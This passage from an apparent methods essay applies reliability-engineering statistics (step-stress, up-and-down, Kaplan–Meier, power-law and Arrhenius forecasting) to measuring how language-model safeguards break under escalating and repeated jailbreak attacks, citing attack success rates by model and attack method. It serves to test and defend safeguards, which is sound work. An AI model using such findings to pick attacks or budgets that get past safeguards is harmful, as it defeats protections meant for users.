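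Jamshidi and colleagues report both a gradual decline and a sudden one. In the gradual decline, deviation builds up over the rounds in a roughly straight line, and they conclude that moral degradation accumulates. But they define accumulated drift as the sum of the sizes of all changes between rounds, so it can't fall, and steady fluctuation would also make it rise in a straight line. For example, a score that alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 has an accumulated drift of 1.0 after ten changes, although it is back where it started.

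The paper's evidence for a sudden decline, or "robustness cliff", is mostly a comparison of answers by their starting score. Answers that started below about 0.4 deteriorated quickly under stress, while those that started above about 0.7 stayed fairly stable. This could mean that weak answers stay weak and strong ones stay strong, whereas a cliff in the step-stress sense would be a sharp fall as the stress on the same model rises.

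Jamshidi and colleagues also describe such falls at high stress, but their table of decline rates contains symbols instead of numbers. Their description of the experiment gives the numbers of prompts, variants and rounds only as N, k and T.

The numerical results conflict. In one table, GPT-4o has the lowest average robustness of the three models, at 0.46, and Llama 3 8B has the highest, at 0.62. In another, GPT-4o is highest at 0.93 and Llama lowest at 0.54. The researchers say they changed the order of the stress factors to see whether it mattered, but they report no comparison between orders. They also had no group of fresh conversations that received all the stress factors at once. The study therefore can't show whether safeguards decline gradually or suddenly, or whether the earlier rounds had any effect beyond that of the stress in the latest message.

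### An experiment to separate level from history

To separate the effect of an attack's level from that of the attacks before it, testers need to send the same level-five message after different histories. One group of conversations would go through levels one to four in order, another would go through them in shuffled order, and a third would start at level five. Jordan's results with harmless questions suggest adding a fourth group, with four neutral exchanges before level five, to measure the effect of conversation length.

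Experimenters should write all messages in advance, use the same requests in every group, and switch off any memory feature. The share of breaks at level five would then support one of several explanations.

| Break rate at level five | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same in all groups | Only the level matters |
| Equal after ordered and shuffled steps, and higher than in the other groups | Pressure accumulates, whatever the order |
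| Higher after ordered steps than after shuffled steps | The gradual rise makes a break more likely |
| Lower after ordered or shuffled steps than in the other groups | Earlier attacks make later ones less likely to work |
| Same in all three groups with earlier messages, but different in fresh sessions | Conversation length matters, not pressure |

Some conversations will break before level five, and dropping them would leave mostly difficult requests in the ordered and shuffled groups. The simplest fix is to continue every conversation to level five and compare whole groups.

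A step-stress test stops at the first break, so its analysis needs the break rate at level five after four refusals. Testers can estimate this rate by comparing conversations that reached level five without a break with fresh ones that start there on the same request, then averaging over requests with the same weights in both groups. They could also write the four refusals themselves and insert them as the model's earlier answers, so that every conversation reaches level five, but inserted refusals may not have the same effect as the model's own.

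In Jordan's data, with 60 requests and ten runs of each, the estimated effect on Opus 5 had a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Most of the variation came from differences between requests, so extra runs of the same requests would help little. Halving the margin would take about 240 requests. Since the effect of earlier turns changed sign between models, a laboratory would also have to repeat the experiment for each model it tests.

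## Designing an escalating test and estimating the threshold

The engineers needed 200 capacitors because the capacitors differed in strength. Copies of one version of a language model all have the same weights, so testing 200 copies is like testing one capacitor 200 times. The variation in an attack test has some other source, and a reported threshold means little unless the testers identify that source.

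### What a threshold describes

The breaking threshold varies because some harmful requests are harder to get through than others, some attackers are more skilled, and the model samples its output randomly. "Half of requests break by level four" describes a population of requests under one attack procedure, while "half of attackers succeed within four hours" describes a population of attackers. If testers repeat one request with one attack, only the random sampling varies, and the threshold describes only that request.

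VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, at least one would succeed 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% of the time with a hundred. The attacks were adaptive, which should have made later attempts better, so the lower observed rates probably mean that some cases were much harder than others.

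*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in ordinary benchmarks by separating a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from that on the wider universe of similar questions. According to *New Report*, in which the US standards agency NIST summarizes the paper, two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe.

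Suppose 52 of 100 harmful requests break by level four, and each request has a fixed strength, so repeating the test would break the same 52. The 52% figure is exact for those 100 requests, but it has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way as an estimate for all similar requests.

Real answers are partly random, so the error depends on both the number of requests, n, and the number of runs of each, m. The standard error of the share broken is √(σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)), where σ_b² is the variance between requests and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same request. If these variances are 0.15 and 0.10, running 100 requests once each gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Running each request ten times reduces it only to 4.0 points, while using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different requests reduces it to 1.6.

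If one team attacks 100 requests, the test samples 100 requests but only one team, so its error bars don't include variation between teams.

### Levels, sessions and stopping rules

Hearing researchers have a similar problem, because a listener hears a faint tone on some trials and misses it on others. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) gives a rule of thumb that preset test levels should span the range from about 10% to about 90% positive responses. Testers often need a small pilot to find that range.

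The spacing of levels should also depend on where the breaks occur. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated attack that worked in successive steps. More than half of its successes came at the first step (247 of 477 against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). A test that used those steps as levels would record all these first-step breaks at level one, so it couldn't show which requests broke most easily. It would need some milder attacks below the first step.

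Each level has to get the same number of attempts, as explained earlier. Whether to open a fresh session for each attempt depends on the claim the test is meant to support, because in a continuing conversation, earlier turns can also affect the result of each attack. Fresh sessions are the better default for a threshold that laboratories want to compare.

Fresh sessions also let testers shuffle the order of the levels. In an ascending test, the hardest attacks come last, so if the developer updates the service halfway through or the testers get tired, any change this causes in the results looks like an effect of the harder attacks.

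Stopping the attacks on a request once it has broken saves effort, but testers then can't see whether it would have held at a higher level. If a request breaks at level two and holds at level three, the levels may be in the wrong order. A sensible compromise is to test a random fifth of the requests at every level, even after they break.

### Ascending tests and the problem of spacing

An ascending test raises the level until the first break. Levitt calls this kind of procedure the method of limits and warns that its estimates can be substantially biased, by an amount that depends on the step size and the starting level.

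The logistic curve used earlier, on which a single attempt at level 8 has an even chance of succeeding, shows how this happens. Suppose testers start at level 1 and make one attempt at each step, each in a fresh session. If they go up one level at a time, half of their runs have ended by level 8. With half-level steps, half have ended by level 7, and with quarter-level steps, by level 6.25. The safeguard is the same in all three tests, but finer steps give the attacker more attempts before reaching a given level.

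In explosives testing, the choice of loads can change how a material is classified. *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials* (Christensen and Novik, 2026) examines the friction test that the United Nations recommends. The operator lowers the load until six trials in a row produce no explosion, then reports the lowest load that did produce one. The UN manual lists standard loads but allows intermediate ones "if necessary". Christensen and Novik tested the explosive PETN both ways. With the standard loads they got 80 newtons, which classes PETN as insensitive, but with every intermediate load they got 48 newtons, which classes it as sensitive.

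One pair of tests could differ by chance, so they also simulated 100,000 tests of each kind on an imaginary material. The material was classed as sensitive in 76.6% of the tests with the standard loads and 87.6% of those with the full set. They conclude that the lowest load that sets off an explosion isn't a well-defined property of a material, whereas the load with a 50% chance of doing so is. An AI laboratory that reports "the first level that broke the model" has the same problem, because the result depends partly on which levels it tested.

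### The up-and-down method

W. J. Dixon and A. M. Mood published the up-and-down method in 1948, after work on explosives during the Second World War. The tester raises the level by one step after each trial without a response and lowers it by one step after each response. The trials soon cluster around the level with a 50% chance of a response, which is the level the method estimates.

The staircase method wastes few trials on levels far from the target, so it can save up to four-fifths of the subjects that a design with preset groups would need, according to *Staircase bioassay* (1991). Levitt recommends continuing until the direction has reversed at least six or eight times. He adds that the method requires only one of the usual assumptions, that responses become more likely as the level rises.

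To apply the method to a language model, testers would draw a new request at random and open a fresh session for each trial. The result is the level at which a single attempt on a randomly chosen request has a 50% chance of succeeding. If they used the same request throughout, they would get the threshold for that request instead.

The method is poor at estimating levels far from the median, but people who worry about safeguards usually care about the level that breaks 10% or 1% of requests. Some variants target other percentages. In the biased coin design, one of those Christensen and Novik tested, the tester steps down after every break but tosses a weighted coin after each refusal to decide whether to step up. To find the 10% level, the tester should step up after an average of one refusal in nine. For the 1% level it would be one in 99, so the stress level would rarely change.

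Small samples also make the error bars unreliable. *An Adequate Infusion Rate of Remimazolam for Induction of General Anesthesia* is a dose-finding study that used the up-and-down method and planned for 44 patients. It reported 90% intervals because 95% intervals generally need 100 or more patients. Christensen and Novik also recommend about 100 trials if anyone will rely on the interval.

An up-and-down test needs fewer trials, but this matters less for language models than for patients. The test has to run one trial at a time, while software can send thousands of automated attacks at once. The method makes most sense when human experts write the attacks and each attempt takes an hour.

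### Separate groups at each level

The third design uses a separate group of fresh attempts at each level, as in the earlier check on attack order, and fits a curve to the success rates. The logistic curve assumes that ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bs, where p is the chance of a break at level s. The threshold for a probability q is then (ln(q/(1 − q)) − a)/b. A probit curve uses the cumulative normal distribution instead.

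The choice between a logistic and a probit curve hardly matters in the middle of the range, but it does in the lower tail. If both curves put the 50% level at 8 and the 10% level at 5.8, the logistic curve puts the 0.1% level at 1.1 and the probit curve puts it at 2.7.

| Design | What it estimates | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending to the first break | Level by which half of requests have broken at least once on that schedule | When readers compare results from schedules with different steps, starting levels or carry-over |
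| Up-and-down | Level with a 50% chance on a single attempt | When there are few reversals, the steps are badly sized or the curve is lopsided |
| Separate groups | Curve of single-attempt chances over the tested range | When the curve has the wrong shape, some requests never break or the service changes during the test |

For automated attacks, separate groups are probably the best choice. They require more trials, but they let testers estimate a whole curve and check whether it fits.

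### A worked example

Suppose testers run an ascending test because they want to know what a patient attacker would achieve. They take 100 requests through four levels, making one attempt per level in a fresh session, and stop attacking each request when it breaks. Five requests break at the first level, 10 at the second, 17 at the third and 20 at the fourth. The other 48 never break.

| Level | Unbroken at the start | New breaks | Hazard | Survival | Share broken so far (95% interval) |
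|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 95% | 5% (2–12%) |
| 2 | 95 | 10 | 10.5% | 85% | 15% (9–24%) |
| 3 | 85 | 17 | 20.0% | 68% | 32% (24–42%) |
| 4 | 68 | 20 | 29.4% | 48% | 52% (43–62%) |

The median breaking level is four, the lowest level by which at least half of the requests have broken. The share broken by level three could be at most about 42%, so the median is above level three. The share broken by level four could be as low as 43%, so the median might also be above level four, the highest level tested. The 95% interval for the median therefore starts at level four and has no upper limit.

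To get a finer estimate, the testers have to assume a curve and fit it by maximum likelihood. They don't know the exact strength of any request. A request that broke at level three held at level two, so its strength lies somewhere between the two, and it contributes F(3) − F(2) to the likelihood. A request that never broke is a censored observation and contributes 1 − F(4). The log-likelihood of the whole test is

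5 ln F(1) + 10 ln[F(2) − F(1)] + 17 ln[F(3) − F(2)] + 20 ln[F(4) − F(3)] + 48 ln[1 − F(4)]

If we assume nothing about the shape of F, the values that maximise this are the observed shares: 5%, 15%, 32% and 52%. If we assume F is a logistic curve, the best fit has its median at level 3.9, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 4.3. The gain in precision comes entirely from assuming that curve and treating the gaps between levels as equal.

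The data also have to contain enough variety. For a step-stress test with two stresses and constant hazards, Martín proves that a unique maximum likelihood estimate exists only if some units fail at each stress and at least one unit is still working at the first inspection at each stress. An attack test would have a similar problem if every break came at the same level, because the results couldn't show how steep the curve is.

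If the testers left out the 48 unbroken requests, the median would drop from level four to level three, because 32 of the remaining 52 broke by level three.

Some requests may also leave the test early for reasons unrelated to the attack. Suppose the budget runs short after level two, and the testers drop 20 of the 85 surviving requests at random. If 13 of the other 65 break at level three, the hazard is still 20%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, as before. Counting breaks would give 28 out of 100, or 72% survival, which makes the safeguard look stronger than it is.

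An ascending test and a test with a separate group at each level can't be expected to agree, because weak requests drop out of the ascending test early. If all requests are equally hard and each attempt is independent, a fresh group attacked only at level four would break at the hazard rate, about 29%. If each request instead has a fixed strength, 52% of the fresh group would break. Real requests presumably fall between these two cases. The median of four therefore applies only to the ascending schedule, and the level at which a single attempt has a 50% chance of breaking a request could be well above four.

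### Why the 90% level is out of reach

Only 52% of requests broke in this test, so any estimate of the level that breaks 90% depends on the assumed shape of the survival curve. The logistic curve gives an estimate of 6.2. A logistic curve in the logarithm of the level fits the four counts about as well but gives 9.8. If some of the 48 unbroken requests can't be broken at any level, there may be no level that breaks 90%.

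The usual error bars don't show this. The 95% interval from the logistic fit runs from 5.4 to 7.0, which excludes the other curve's estimate.

Extending the test helps only up to a point. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tracks how many prompts survive as the number of attempts grows, and finds that the far end of the curve depends on the single hardest prompt in the sample. With a larger sample, the curve follows the general pattern for more attempts before this happens. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), many requests survived 100 attempts, and the fitted curve did not match the data at that point, so the paper makes no predictions beyond it.

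### Discovery curves for five AI agents

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to AI agents, models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. The study used 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 requests. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies per request, with up to ten turns of conversation for each, and stopped at the first success. If all ten strategies failed, the request counted as censored.

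Let Dis(s) be the share of requests broken by the s-th strategy, estimated with the Kaplan–Meier method. Talokar and colleagues plot this as a discovery curve, which is the survival curve upside down. They summarise it with a measure called Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD), the sum of the curve's values up to the last strategy:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

The score runs from 0, if nothing ever breaks, to 10, if everything breaks at the first strategy, so it can distinguish two agents that end with the same success rate but break at different speeds.

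The table gives the English results for the five agents, all from 2025. The task score is AgentHarm's measure of how much of the harmful task the agent carried out.

| Agent | Requests broken within ten strategies | Task score, single prompt | Task score, up to ten strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 45.9 | 50.9 |
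| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 16.0 | 32.3 |

RMJD and the task score after ten strategies rank the agents similarly, with Qwen3-Next the easiest to break and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest. Testing with a single prompt would have ranked them differently, with Gemini 3 Flash as the most harmful.

These curves measure effort rather than intensity, because the attacker wrote its strategies to differ from one another, not to get progressively stronger. The intervals around the curves may also be too narrow, because they treat the 176 requests as independent even though each task appears in four wordings. If the correlation between wordings of the same task were 0.5, the 176 requests would carry about as much information as 70 independent ones.

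In the worked example, with levels in place of strategies, RMJD is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.32 + 0.52 = 1.04 out of a possible 4, with a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 1.28. This is the average score if each request gets four points for breaking at level one, three at level two, two at level three, one at level four and none for surviving. RMJD is a useful summary of how quickly requests break, but it isn't a threshold. A model on which 26 requests broke at level one and the other 74 never broke would also score 1.04, though its median would be outside the tested range.

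*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same measure: the average number of calls to the target model until the first success, counting requests that never break at the full budget. In the worked example, the equivalent average is 3.48 levels per request. RMJD equals the number of levels plus one, minus this average, minus the share of requests that survived: 5 − 3.48 − 0.48 = 1.04. Both measures change with the maximum budget, so readers can compare them only between tests with the same limit.

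### Four checks of stability

A threshold is stable if it varies by no more than a preset tolerance across repeated runs, schedules, testing teams and dates. Any such comparison must meet two conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for attack success rates. The quantities being estimated must be meaningful to compare, and each result must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

Small tests rarely find a significant difference, so the lack of one doesn't show that two runs agree. With 100 requests per run and the logistic fit above, two estimates would have to differ by almost 0.6 of a level for the difference to be significant. To have an 80% chance of showing that two runs agree to within half a level, testers would need about 290 requests in each.

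The easiest check is to repeat the test, first with the same requests, attacks and model version but new random draws, then with a new sample of requests. If the threshold moves only when the requests change, the original sample was too small or too different from the new one.

To check the schedule, testers can halve the steps, start from a different level and shuffle the order. The level at which the first break occurs will shift, as it did for PETN, but the single-attempt threshold should not. Testers also need to vary the call budget. In a comparison of two automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B by He and colleagues, TAP had broken 60.5% of requests after five calls and Best-of-N had broken 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%, so a scale based on the five-call results would rank the attacks in the wrong order for a test of that length.

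Agreement between teams is much harder to get. With 100 calls per request, He and colleagues found that Best-of-N broke 54.5% of requests on GPT-4o and 71.0% on one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, while TAP broke 85.0% on GPT-4o and only 22.5% on the other model. TAP was therefore the stronger attack on GPT-4o but the weaker one on the gpt-oss model, and a team using Best-of-N would disagree with a team using TAP about which model was safer. In Talokar and colleagues' system, the planner, which devises the attack strategies, mattered most. Using weaker models to carry out and grade the attacks changed the average task score by less than three points, but also using a weaker planner cut it from 69.7 to 58.8.

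Several teams can estimate how much results vary between teams by testing the same model version with the same requests and written rules, while each devises its own attacks. Even with five teams, the true spread could be nearly three times the observed one. The teams should also grade a sample of each other's transcripts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a grader that is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable systems but makes different kinds of mistakes on them, so the expected measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

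All the teams also have to estimate the same quantity. Christensen and Novik describe an international comparison of explosives laboratories in which many participants insisted on using the UN procedures, which made a proper statistical comparison of the results impossible.

*Red Teaming*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, warns against comparing attack success rates across time or settings. Testers can make comparisons over time more reliable by saving the exact attacks and requests and rerunning them months later on both the commercial model and an open-weight model whose files they have kept. If the open-weight model's threshold has moved, something in the test has changed, such as the grader. If only the commercial model's threshold has moved, the developer has probably changed the model or its filters. Saved attacks can't show whether attackers have improved, so the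 later test also needs a team free to write new ones.

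## Predicting failure at attack levels that were not tested

Only 52% of requests broke in the worked example, and two curves that fitted the results about equally well gave 6.2 and 9.8 as the attack level at which 90% would break. In accelerated life tests, engineers use an acceleration law to predict failure at untested stress levels, but nobody has such a law for attacks of increasing strength. The best candidate describes what happens when an attacker repeats the same attack many times.

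### Acceleration factors

The simplest law is the scale-accelerated failure-time model. It assumes that a higher stress divides every unit's life by the same number, the acceleration factor (AF):

life on test = life in normal use / AF

If the factor is 20, a unit that would last 2,000 hours in normal use fails after 100 hours on test, and one that would last 10,000 hours fails after 500. The time by which 1% of units fail shrinks by the same factor as the time by which half fail, so engineers can multiply any failure time on the test curve by 20 to get the matching time for normal use.

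Escobar and Meeker treat this model as a special case. In more general models, the factor differs between early and late failures, and the failure curves at two stresses can cross.

The curves for different jailbreak methods do cross. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) compared automated attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. One method broke more requests on the first attempt, but another had overtaken it by the 15th. The ranking of the two attacks that He and colleagues ran on Llama 3.1 8B also reversed, somewhere between 5 and 100 calls. No single factor can turn one of these curves into the other, so the simplest acceleration model fails for these pairs of attacks.

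### The Arrhenius relation and the inverse power law

For temperature, engineers usually calculate the factor from the Arrhenius relation, which Svante Arrhenius found by experiment in the late 1800s. It makes the rate of a chemical reaction proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1/11,605 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. E is the activation energy, the minimum energy that a simple reaction needs to get going. Dividing the rate on test by the rate in use gives

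AF = exp[E × (11,605/T_use − 11,605/T_test)]

Suppose a component will run at 55 °C (328.15 K) and engineers test it at 125 °C (398.15 K). The difference in the round brackets is about 6.22. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the factor is e^4.35, or about 78. With 0.5 eV, it is about 22. If half the components fail within 1,000 hours on test, their forecast median life in use is nearly nine years at 0.7 eV and about two and a half years at 0.5 eV.

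Engineers therefore need a good value for the activation energy, either from earlier work or from tests at several temperatures. Escobar and Meeker describe an electronic device with a failure-rate target for up to 30,000 hours at 10 °C. None of the 30 units tested at 10 °C failed, while 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C, so the forecast for 10 °C depends almost entirely on the three hotter groups.

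For voltage and pressure, engineers more often use the inverse power law, in which AF = (test stress / use stress)^n. The generator insulation described earlier works at 120 V/mm, and its estimated exponent n is 9. A test at 170 V/mm shortens its life by a factor of (170/120)^9, or about 23. The factor would be about 11 with an exponent of 7, and about 46 with an exponent of 11.

Escobar and Meeker give a physical explanation for this law. If the insulation's strength declines as a power of its age, and a piece fails once its strength drops below the applied voltage, then the time to failure is an inverse power of the voltage. They add that this explanation doesn't rest on knowledge of what happens to the material at the molecular level. The explanation wouldn't apply to attacks in fresh sessions, because those attacks don't weaken a language model.

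### What justifies an extrapolation

Extrapolation requires a known kind of failure, a curve backed by theory or long experience, and a product that fails in the same way on test as in use. A curve chosen only because it fits the test data can give nonsense outside the tested range. The Arrhenius relation has such a long record with motor insulation that, according to Wayne Nelson, a mismatch casts doubt on the test results rather than on the relation.

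A made-up example shows what can happen when the main cause of failure changes between test and use. Suppose two reactions can each cause failure, at rates that stay constant over time. Reaction A has an activation energy of 1.0 eV, and reaction B has one of 0.3 eV. At the test temperature of 125 °C, A causes 90% of failures and B causes the other 10%. Cooling to the use temperature of 55 °C slows A by a factor of about 500 but B by a factor of only about 6.5. B now causes about 90% of failures, and the average life is about 58 times as long as on test. An engineer who had noticed only A would have predicted a life about 500 times as long.

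### Testing low and predicting high

Engineers test at high stress to predict failure at low stress, but safeguard testers usually have to predict failure at higher stress than they tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply wrongly with one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred.

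(A laboratory's experts may well be more skilled than most users, and a forecast for the average user would go downwards, as in engineering. But people mostly want a breaking threshold because of the most determined attackers.)

The direction of extrapolation matters because new kinds of failure tend to appear at higher stress. In the second insulation test, a new kind of failure appeared at 361 kV/mm, but the analysts could drop that level because they were predicting for 50 kV/mm. Someone predicting for 500 kV/mm would have needed that level most. If the test had stopped at 219 kV/mm, they would have found no sign of the new failure in the data.

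The same could happen with a chatbot that has both refusal training and an output filter. If attacks at levels one to four rarely get past the refusal training, the tests provide almost no data on the filter. At level six, most attacks might get past the refusal training and reach the filter, and the break rate could then be far above or below the rate predicted from the earlier levels.

Repeating one attack is the most promising case for a law, because each attempt faces the same safeguard in the same way. The washing-machine test relied on a similar assumption, that faster use doesn't change the number of cycles to failure. Escobar and Meeker call this reciprocity, and it sometimes fails. A toaster has to cool down between cycles, and some copier parts last for more cycles when the machine prints faster. For a language model in fresh sessions, a thousand attempts in an hour should have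 the same effect as a thousand spread over a year, provided the developer doesn't update the model or block the account.

### Why repeated attempts give a power law

If every attempt at a request has the same chance p of breaking a model, the model's chance of surviving k independent attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Earlier researchers repeatedly attacked several leading models with 159 harmful requests, and for most models the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the individual requests in that data and found that each one followed the exponential curve.

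The explanation is that p varies between requests. Let f(p) be the density of p across requests, so that f(p) is high where many requests have similar rates. The share still unbroken after k attempts is

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, from p = 0 to 1

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is close to 1/k or smaller. Only the hardest requests still count, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) there, for some constants C and b. Substituting u = kp gives

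U(k) ≈ C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du, from u = 0 to ∞

The remaining integral doesn't depend on k, so the unbroken share falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the overall curve follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must scale as p^(b−1).

The exponent makes an enormous difference to a forecast. Suppose 10% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts.

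| Attempts | Unbroken if b = 0.3 | Unbroken if b = 0.6 | Unbroken if all requests share one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 2.5% | one in 10 billion |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.6% | practically none |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 0.04% | practically none |

When 10% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts each, an attacker would need 200 attempts per request in total to reach 1% if all requests shared one rate, but about 215,000 under the power law with b = 0.3. The totals differ because of the hazard, which is the share of remaining requests that the next attempt breaks. With a shared rate, the hazard stays at about 2.3%. Under the power law, it is about b/k at attempt k, so with b = 0.3 it falls from 0.3% at the hundredth attempt to 0.003% at the ten-thousandth. It falls only because the easy requests break first.

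One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law, and its unbroken share fell faster than any power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that attackers broke every request within the permitted number of attempts, so the model had no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

### Extrapolating the number of attempts

Plotting the results for small k on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line often gives poor forecasts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The plotted points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The results may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k beyond those tested.

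Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. The first term dominates for small k, and extending a line through the results at one and ten attempts would give a forecast of about 0.012% unbroken after 10,000. The true share would be about 0.41%, more than 30 times as high, because nearly all of it comes from the second term by then. Kazdan and colleagues found that straight-line forecasts on real data often implied success rates above 100%.

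They instead estimate how p varies between requests and calculate the curve from that. They assume that p follows a distribution from the beta family, a flexible set of distributions between 0 and 1 whose density near zero behaves like a power of p. They fit it directly to the number of successes and attempts for each request, so a request with no successes in 50 attempts counts as hard to break but not impossible. They also make more attempts on hard requests, which determine the far end of the curve, by always choosing the next request from those with the fewest successes so far.

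Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests, mathematics problems and programming tasks, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. They used roughly one to a hundred attempts per problem to predict success rates for up to 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were closer to the true rates than those of other methods across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth as large. The method Schaeffer and colleagues had used to fit their distributions consistently underestimated success rates over many attempts, which would make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

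The new method's most impressive results come from a simulation that used 256 attempts in total on 64 problems to forecast the outcome of 1,000 attempts per problem. The typical error was about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 17 points for the older method with evenly spread attempts. But the simulated values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which made forecasting easy with the new method because that spread is a beta distribution with few very hard problems. Kazdan and colleagues say that on the real data they couldn't easily separate the benefit of concentrating on hard problems from that of the better fit.

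Feng and colleagues tested a similar approach on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two models and two graders, twelve combinations in all. They fit a beta distribution to n attempts per request, but use only its exponent, α, which plays the role of b. The forecast starts from the unbroken share they actually observed:

U(N) = U(n) × (n/N)^α

Predictions of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method that takes each request's observed rate as exact had an average error of 12.04 points, mainly because it treats a request with no breaks in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

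Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exactly right. The worst forecast was a success rate of 82.5%, and the true rate was 88.6%. An error of a few percentage points in the success rate can be a large relative error in the share of requests that remain unbroken. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the forecast was that 3.6% of requests would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, but the true share was 1.3%.

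The formula can also estimate a breaking threshold in attempts. For three combinations, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate how many it would take to break 95% of requests. They got 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good estimates, though for targets close to the number of attempts already made. (The paper remarks that risk grows quickly when α is small, but its own formula gives the opposite. To halve an unbroken share of 10% at 100 attempts takes about 1,000 attempts if α is 0.3 and about 320 if it is 0.6.)

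### An exponent that drifts

A forecast that is nearly always slightly too low suggests that the unbroken share falls faster than a fixed power law allows, as *Escaping Alignment* argues. It replaces the beta distribution with a nearly log-normal one, in which the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve. This leaves fewer extremely hard requests, and the exponent rises slowly with more attempts. In one set of results, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

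The paper fitted its model to 100 random variations of each of 400 requests, then predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations. For two small Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution of Feng and colleagues. With stricter graders, the paper's model did about as well or better, while a fixed power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the Qwen model and the grader.

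In this test, the model answered each of the 100 variations 300 times. That makes 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as in the longer attack being predicted, so the test was less demanding than it appears. It is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a laboratory could save much sampling. Most of the experiments also added random noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a user of a commercial chatbot can't do.

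In the earlier example, the forecast of 2.5% unbroken at 10,000 attempts would be too high if the exponent drifted upward. If it averaged 0.6 between 100 and 10,000 attempts instead of staying at 0.3, only 0.6% would remain unbroken. The forecast can also be too low. If some requests never break, the unbroken share levels off, and all of these laws eventually predict too many breaks.

### An Arrhenius law for sampling temperature

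*Escaping Alignment* also tests the Arrhenius relation itself, with sampling temperature in place of physical temperature. In its model, the chance of a break is e^(−α − η/T), where T is the sampling temperature and α and η are two barriers to a harmful answer. (This α is unrelated to the exponent above.) Raising the temperature makes only the second barrier easier to cross, whereas in the ordinary Arrhenius relation it would make both easier to cross.

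If a request breaks once in 1,000 attempts at temperature 1, the ordinary relation predicts one break in a million attempts at temperature 0.5. The two-barrier version predicts about seven if α is 2. For 100 requests, the researcher fitted the two-barrier version at temperature 1 and used it to predict break rates at four other temperatures. Its errors were about one-eighth to one-quarter as large as those of the ordinary relation.

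This formula is the closest thing to an engineer's acceleration law in the research on jailbreaks, because it predicts failure at stress levels that weren't used to fit it. However, its scope seems narrow. It predicts that breaks disappear as the sampling temperature approaches 0, but in Broadwater's tests 5.36% of Gemma's answers were harmful at temperature 0. A higher temperature also isn't a stronger attack in the sense that matters to a regulator, so the formula can't predict failure at attack level six from results at level four.

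### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

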